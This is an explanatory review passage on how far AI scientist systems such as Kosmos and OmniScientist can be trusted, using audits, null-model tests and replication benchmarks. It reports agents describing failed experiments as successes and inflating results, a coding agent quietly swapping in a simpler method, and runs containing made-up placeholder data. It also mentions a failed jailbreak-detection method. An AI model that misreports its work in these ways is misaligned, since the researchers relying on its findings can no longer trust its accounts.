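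By this measure, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was ahead of the experts, reaching their level with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The task is easier than Co-Scientist's in one important way, because the model sees each result before it chooses again and can abandon a bad idea after one failed experiment. Co-Scientist's tournament ranks hypotheses without that feedback.

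## Kosmos: how often an AI scientist's findings hold up

Co-Scientist gives scientists a ranked list of hypotheses to test. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, tests its own hypotheses on a dataset the user supplies and reports the results as findings. The paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and an audit in which experts judged 79.4% of a sample of its statements correct. Every statement in a Kosmos report links to the code or paper behind it, but the links don't indicate which statements are more likely to be wrong.

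### From a dataset to a report

A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, such as finding out which metabolic changes protect the brains of cooled mice. Kosmos then works in cycles:

1. It starts up to ten tasks in parallel. A data analysis agent writes and runs code in a notebook, or a literature agent searches for papers and reads them.
2. It adds a summary of each result to a shared record, which the developers call a world model.
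3. It consults the record and proposes tasks for the next cycle.
4. When it judges the objective complete, it writes up three or four discoveries and cites a notebook or a paper for each statement.

A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, executes 42,000 lines of code, and reads 1,500 papers. The shared record lets one analysis build on another without a model having to read all this material at once. Later tasks start from summaries of earlier output, so a mistake in a summary can cause further errors even if the original output was right.

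Seven scientists who tried Kosmos estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average. The developers estimated 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. Their estimate measures only the amount of work, so it would be the same if every analysis were wrong.

### Links to wrong statements

One Kosmos report stated that the level of the molecule carnosine in mouse brains had a strong and significant negative correlation with the share of certain lipids. An expert who repeated the analysis found a weak correlation with a p-value of about 0.3, and concluded that the agent had mixed up the values of some of the mice. The code linked to such a statement runs and prints the reported figure, so finding the mistake requires a new analysis of the data.

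A citation can also be real but support only part of a statement. Kosmos wrote that carnosine has a specialised role at cell membranes, where it binds metals and removes certain harmful molecules. An expert confirmed that carnosine binds metals but found little support for the rest.

Another report, on scarring of the heart, contains a strong result and a weak one. Kosmos and a human team each analysed the same genetic data and found 32 proteins linked to scarring, 31 of them in common. Both identified SOD2 as the main protein. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting the binding site of a small RNA molecule, but current databases list no predicted site at that position.

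### The audit

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. The experts could read the report and use the dataset but did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. They checked data analyses with their own code and literature statements with their own searches. For interpretations, they judged whether the statement followed reasonably from the results described. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, help that an ordinary reader does not get.

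The published percentages match the counts below. The confidence intervals treat the statements as independent.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The true uncertainty is larger, because statements in one report share a dataset and often build on each other. If an agent mixes up the data from different mice, every statement that uses those data may be wrong. With 34 statements per report, even a correlation of 0.05 between the verdicts within a report would make the 102 statements equivalent to about 38 independent ones and widen the overall interval to 64–89%.

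Three reports are also too few to show how accuracy varies between fields or users. The developers chose the reports, and the audit doesn't indicate whether they were better than average. A random sample of customers' runs would be more informative, since many customers probably supply messier data and vaguer objectives than the company's collaborators did.

The 57.9% for interpretations is in one respect too generous. The instructions told experts to assume that the results behind an interpretation were correct, so the figure leaves out errors in those results. If an interpretation depends on one data analysis, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that both are sound is

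0.855 × 0.579 = 0.50

With two data analyses behind it, the chance is 0.42. Interpretations are also the statements that a laboratory is most likely to act on.

In one rejected interpretation, Kosmos described a change in the brain fats of cooled mice as an adaptation that could help cell membranes work in the cold. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of lipids in these mice, compared with 30.0% in mice that had the same treatment but were kept warm. The expert found the difference too small to support that conclusion, especially since untreated mice were in between at 30.6%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

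In the company's announcement *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warn customers about the same tendency and say it gets worse in longer runs. They often run Kosmos several times on one objective because different runs follow different leads. A user who keeps the most impressive run faces the same selection effect as a program search that keeps its highest-scoring program.

The paper also presents seven discoveries in detail. Three reproduced findings that human researchers had already made, including the main result of the mouse study, which was unpublished at the time. This is good evidence that Kosmos can carry out such analyses. But preliminary runs for three of the seven discoveries produced different results, depending on how the scientists prepared the data. The examples therefore don't show how often a run leads to a discovery.

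### Confidence in a single statement

Mitchener and colleagues do not describe a confidence score for individual statements, and they write that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important. Each discovery contains about 25 statements, so at the audited error rate about five are wrong, and readers have to check the statements themselves to find them.

A reader could use a statement's type as a crude confidence score, giving every data analysis 85.5%, every literature statement 82.1% and every interpretation 57.9%. On the audited statements, this score has an AUROC of 0.64 and a Brier skill of 0.07. Both figures are slightly optimistic because the percentages were calculated from the same statements. The score gives readers a reason to be careful with interpretations, but it can't help them choose between two data analyses.

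An audit of calibration would need a probability for every statement, recorded before the experts judge it and hidden from them. It would also need many more statements. To measure the accuracy of a group that is about 80% correct to within 5 percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 statements

Five groups with different levels of confidence would therefore require about 1,230 statements. If the mix of types stayed the same, about 660 would be data analyses. Repeating those would take an expert about 1,300 hours, at the developers' estimate of two hours each. A second expert would have to judge some of the statements again to show how often the experts are wrong.

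Agreement between repeated analyses is an obvious candidate for the confidence score. For two of the seven discoveries, the developers had the data analysis agent repeat the main analysis several times, and the results were consistent. They did not compare this agreement with the experts' verdicts. Repeated runs could also all make the same mistake, as samples of generated code often do.

### Three hypotheses and random genes

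Repeating an analysis shows whether a pattern is in the data, but many patterns in biological data mean little. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) therefore compared three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology with null models, which show what results to expect if the genes Kosmos picked are not special.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control the response to DNA damage. The test had four steps:

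1. For each of four human cell lines, they averaged the activity of five DNA damage response genes before radiation. Kosmos had chosen these genes.
2. They averaged how much nine genes controlled by p53 increased their activity six hours after radiation.
3. They ranked the cell lines on both measures and computed the correlation between the rankings.
4. They repeated the calculation with 10,000 random sets of five genes in place of the ones Kosmos had chosen.

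The correlation was −0.40, so cell lines with more active repair genes tended to have slightly weaker responses. A correlation at least this strong, whether positive or negative, appeared for 75.6% of the random gene sets, and Nusrat and Nusrat classified the hypothesis as false.

The small number of cell lines explains this result almost completely. For four items, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10

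where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. There are only 24 ways to order four cell lines, and 18 of them, or 75%, give a correlation of 0.4 or stronger in one direction or the other. Two of the 24 orders give a perfect correlation, so even a perfect result would turn up by chance 8.3% of the time and miss the usual 5% threshold. It would be more accurate to say that the data could not have supported the hypothesis than that the hypothesis is false. Kosmos had presented it as an interesting discovery anyway.

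The other two results were better.

| Hypothesis | Result | Random genes that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA repair genes predict the p53 response (4 cell lines) | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| The gene CDO1 predicts the response of a group of genes (16 breast cancer cell lines) | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment (248 patients) | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% | Uncertain |

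Concordance, which is similar to AUROC, is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher risk score relapses first. The twelve genes did better than most random sets on this measure, but 37% of random sets had at least as large an effect on the risk of relapse, so the verdict was "uncertain". Kosmos had also named OGT along with CDO1, but 34% of random genes had a correlation at least as strong as OGT's.

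Even the CDO1 result needs confirmation in new cell lines, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the same data that Kosmos had analysed. Comparing CDO1 with random genes is a fair test only if Kosmos did not pick it for its correlation. If the dataset covers 20,000 genes, about 80 of them would correlate at least this strongly, and a search through all of them would be bound to find one. The test also falls slightly short of POPPER's standard, since its p-value of 0.0039 converts to an e-value of 8, below the required 10.

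One success in three hypotheses is consistent with the 79.4% from the audit, because a correctly reported correlation of −0.40 would pass an audit that repeats the calculation, even though the correlation is no evidence for the hypothesis.

### Failed experiments reported as successes

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, found similar overstatement in their own system. Six agents, mostly running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, developed machine-learning ideas and planned and evaluated the experiments, while Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. Three of four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and took 48 of 254 submissions.

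The agents often reported success when an experiment had plainly failed, and they described ordinary results as "the first ever" or as seminal. Trehan and Chopra traced much of this to the agents evaluating experiments from summary files written during the work instead of from the raw logs, so an optimistic summary led to an optimistic evaluation. Kosmos also plans its next steps from summaries, although its reports link to the original notebooks.

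In one failed attempt, the agents tried to test a new way of training a model to control a simulated robot. The program mistakenly gave the model zeros instead of real rewards, so part of the model had nothing to learn from. The agents went ahead with the test even though the standard method, their baseline for comparison, performed 95% below its published level.

An evaluation agent caught this problem and rated the experiment a poor implementation of the plan. In another attempt, it found that Claude Code had replaced the planned method with a simpler one after running into time limits. It also found that the new method and the comparison both had perfect scores because the task was too easy, so the experiment could not test the hypothesis. The agents found these serious errors only after the experiments were over.

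The successful paper was about a confidence signal. Its original hypothesis was that a chatbot answers inconsistently when a prompt is designed to get past its safety rules, so disagreement between samples would expose such prompts. The method missed 85% to 98% of them, largely because well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time. The system then changed the paper's topic to why the method had failed. People still had to point out unusable outputs and tone down the claims in the draft.

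Four attempts are too few to estimate how common these failures are, and the models are now old. Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators, whether programs or models, work from raw logs and original data.

### Checking a paper against the execution record

OmniScientist builds this advice into ordinary program code. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScientist*, describe a system that takes raw data such as images, sound recordings or earthquake signals and produces a finished paper. It keeps a record of everything its programs read and printed. A result can go into the paper only if it passes these checks:

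- The agent loaded the real dataset, and at least one program ran successfully.
- Every number in the result appears in the printed output of a program.
- The correction for multiple tests counts every test the agent tried, including those it dropped.
- The main finding comes from an analysis that supported it.

A second check compares the numbers and claims in the finished paper with the same record.

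The third rule prevents a common error, which is correcting only for the tests that get reported. Under Bonferroni's correction, for example, an agent that ran 20 tests has to use a threshold of 0.25% for each instead of 5%. If it reported only its two best tests and corrected for just those two, the threshold would be 2.5%, ten times too high.

The checks prevent invented numbers, but a wrong number can still pass if a faulty program printed it, as the correlation from the mixed-up mice would have. The published results suggest that such errors are common when the underlying model is weak. Two small language models rated the papers for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Papers written with Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 7.7, while those written with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B averaged 4.8 under the same checks. Even with Sonnet, the paper on condensed matter scored 1.0. No human experts rated the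 papers, so these scores are uncertain.

In a study of earthquake recordings, the agent noticed a burst of movement in a recording labelled as noise and checked how many other "noise" recordings contained one. It built a detector that flagged about 1% of artificial noise, which served as a null model, and 163 of the 750 recordings, or 21.7%. That is solid evidence of an unusual pattern, and the number can be traced to the program that produced it. But one of the paper's figure captions describes 21.7% of the noise labels as "real events". The test did not establish that the bursts were earthquakes, and a check that matches numbers to printed output can't catch a change in what a number means.

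### Evidence that outsiders can check

Outsiders can do checks like these only if developers publish the records. Most of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed came with their code, but only nine came with random seeds or execution traces. A language model's output varies from run to run, so someone who has only the code can start a new run but can't follow how the system reached the published result. Mitchener and colleagues note that separate Kosmos runs may not make the same discoveries, so the saved notebooks are essential for checking any particular discovery.

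The survey probably gives a fair picture of what developers release, since a second reader who classified ten of the systems agreed with 90% of the first reader's labels for released material. However, Ding and colleagues did not try to run any of the code, so the share of systems whose results an outsider could reproduce may be even lower. Developers were more open about selection, explaining for two thirds of the systems how the published result had been chosen from the attempts.

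Replication benchmarks offer a more direct test, because they use results that are already known. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) describes one that Edison Scientific published in August 2026. The benchmark has 20 tasks, each based on a published computational biology study. The agent receives the study's raw data, its objective and a general plan of the methods, and must produce between 4 and 14 specific results, such as a table of genes that differ between two groups. A program compares all 138 results with the published ones.

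At first, GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 13 models, reproducing 48% of the results on average. Two months later, in mid-October, newer models had raised the top score by only about four points. The leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* page (2026) then showed Gemini 4 Argon at 52%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%.

Most failures happened early. Across the original 13 models, agents reproduced 30% of the results that come directly from the raw data and 24% of those that need three or more stages of analysis. If a late result can be right only when the earlier ones are, roughly 80% of the analyses that got the early results right also got the late ones right. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Weak runs often stopped too soon or repeated the same failing step, and some contained made-up placeholder data, which a reader who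 saw only the final table might not notice.

Experts confirmed 85.5% of Kosmos's data analyses, but this figure is not directly comparable to scores on BixBench3, where even the strongest models reproduced only about half of the results. BixBench3 agents have to follow a given plan from raw data and match a published result, and they can fail because the published study contains an error. Kosmos chooses its own analyses, mostly on data that scientists have already prepared, and the experts accepted a statement if its central idea held up.

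Kosmos does not appear on the leaderboard. Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of our Platform Agents*, call Kosmos "extremely difficult to benchmark" because of its complexity. The 2025 version could not have been run on BixBench3 anyway, because it handled datasets of up to about 5 gigabytes and the smallest in BixBench3 is 7 gigabytes.
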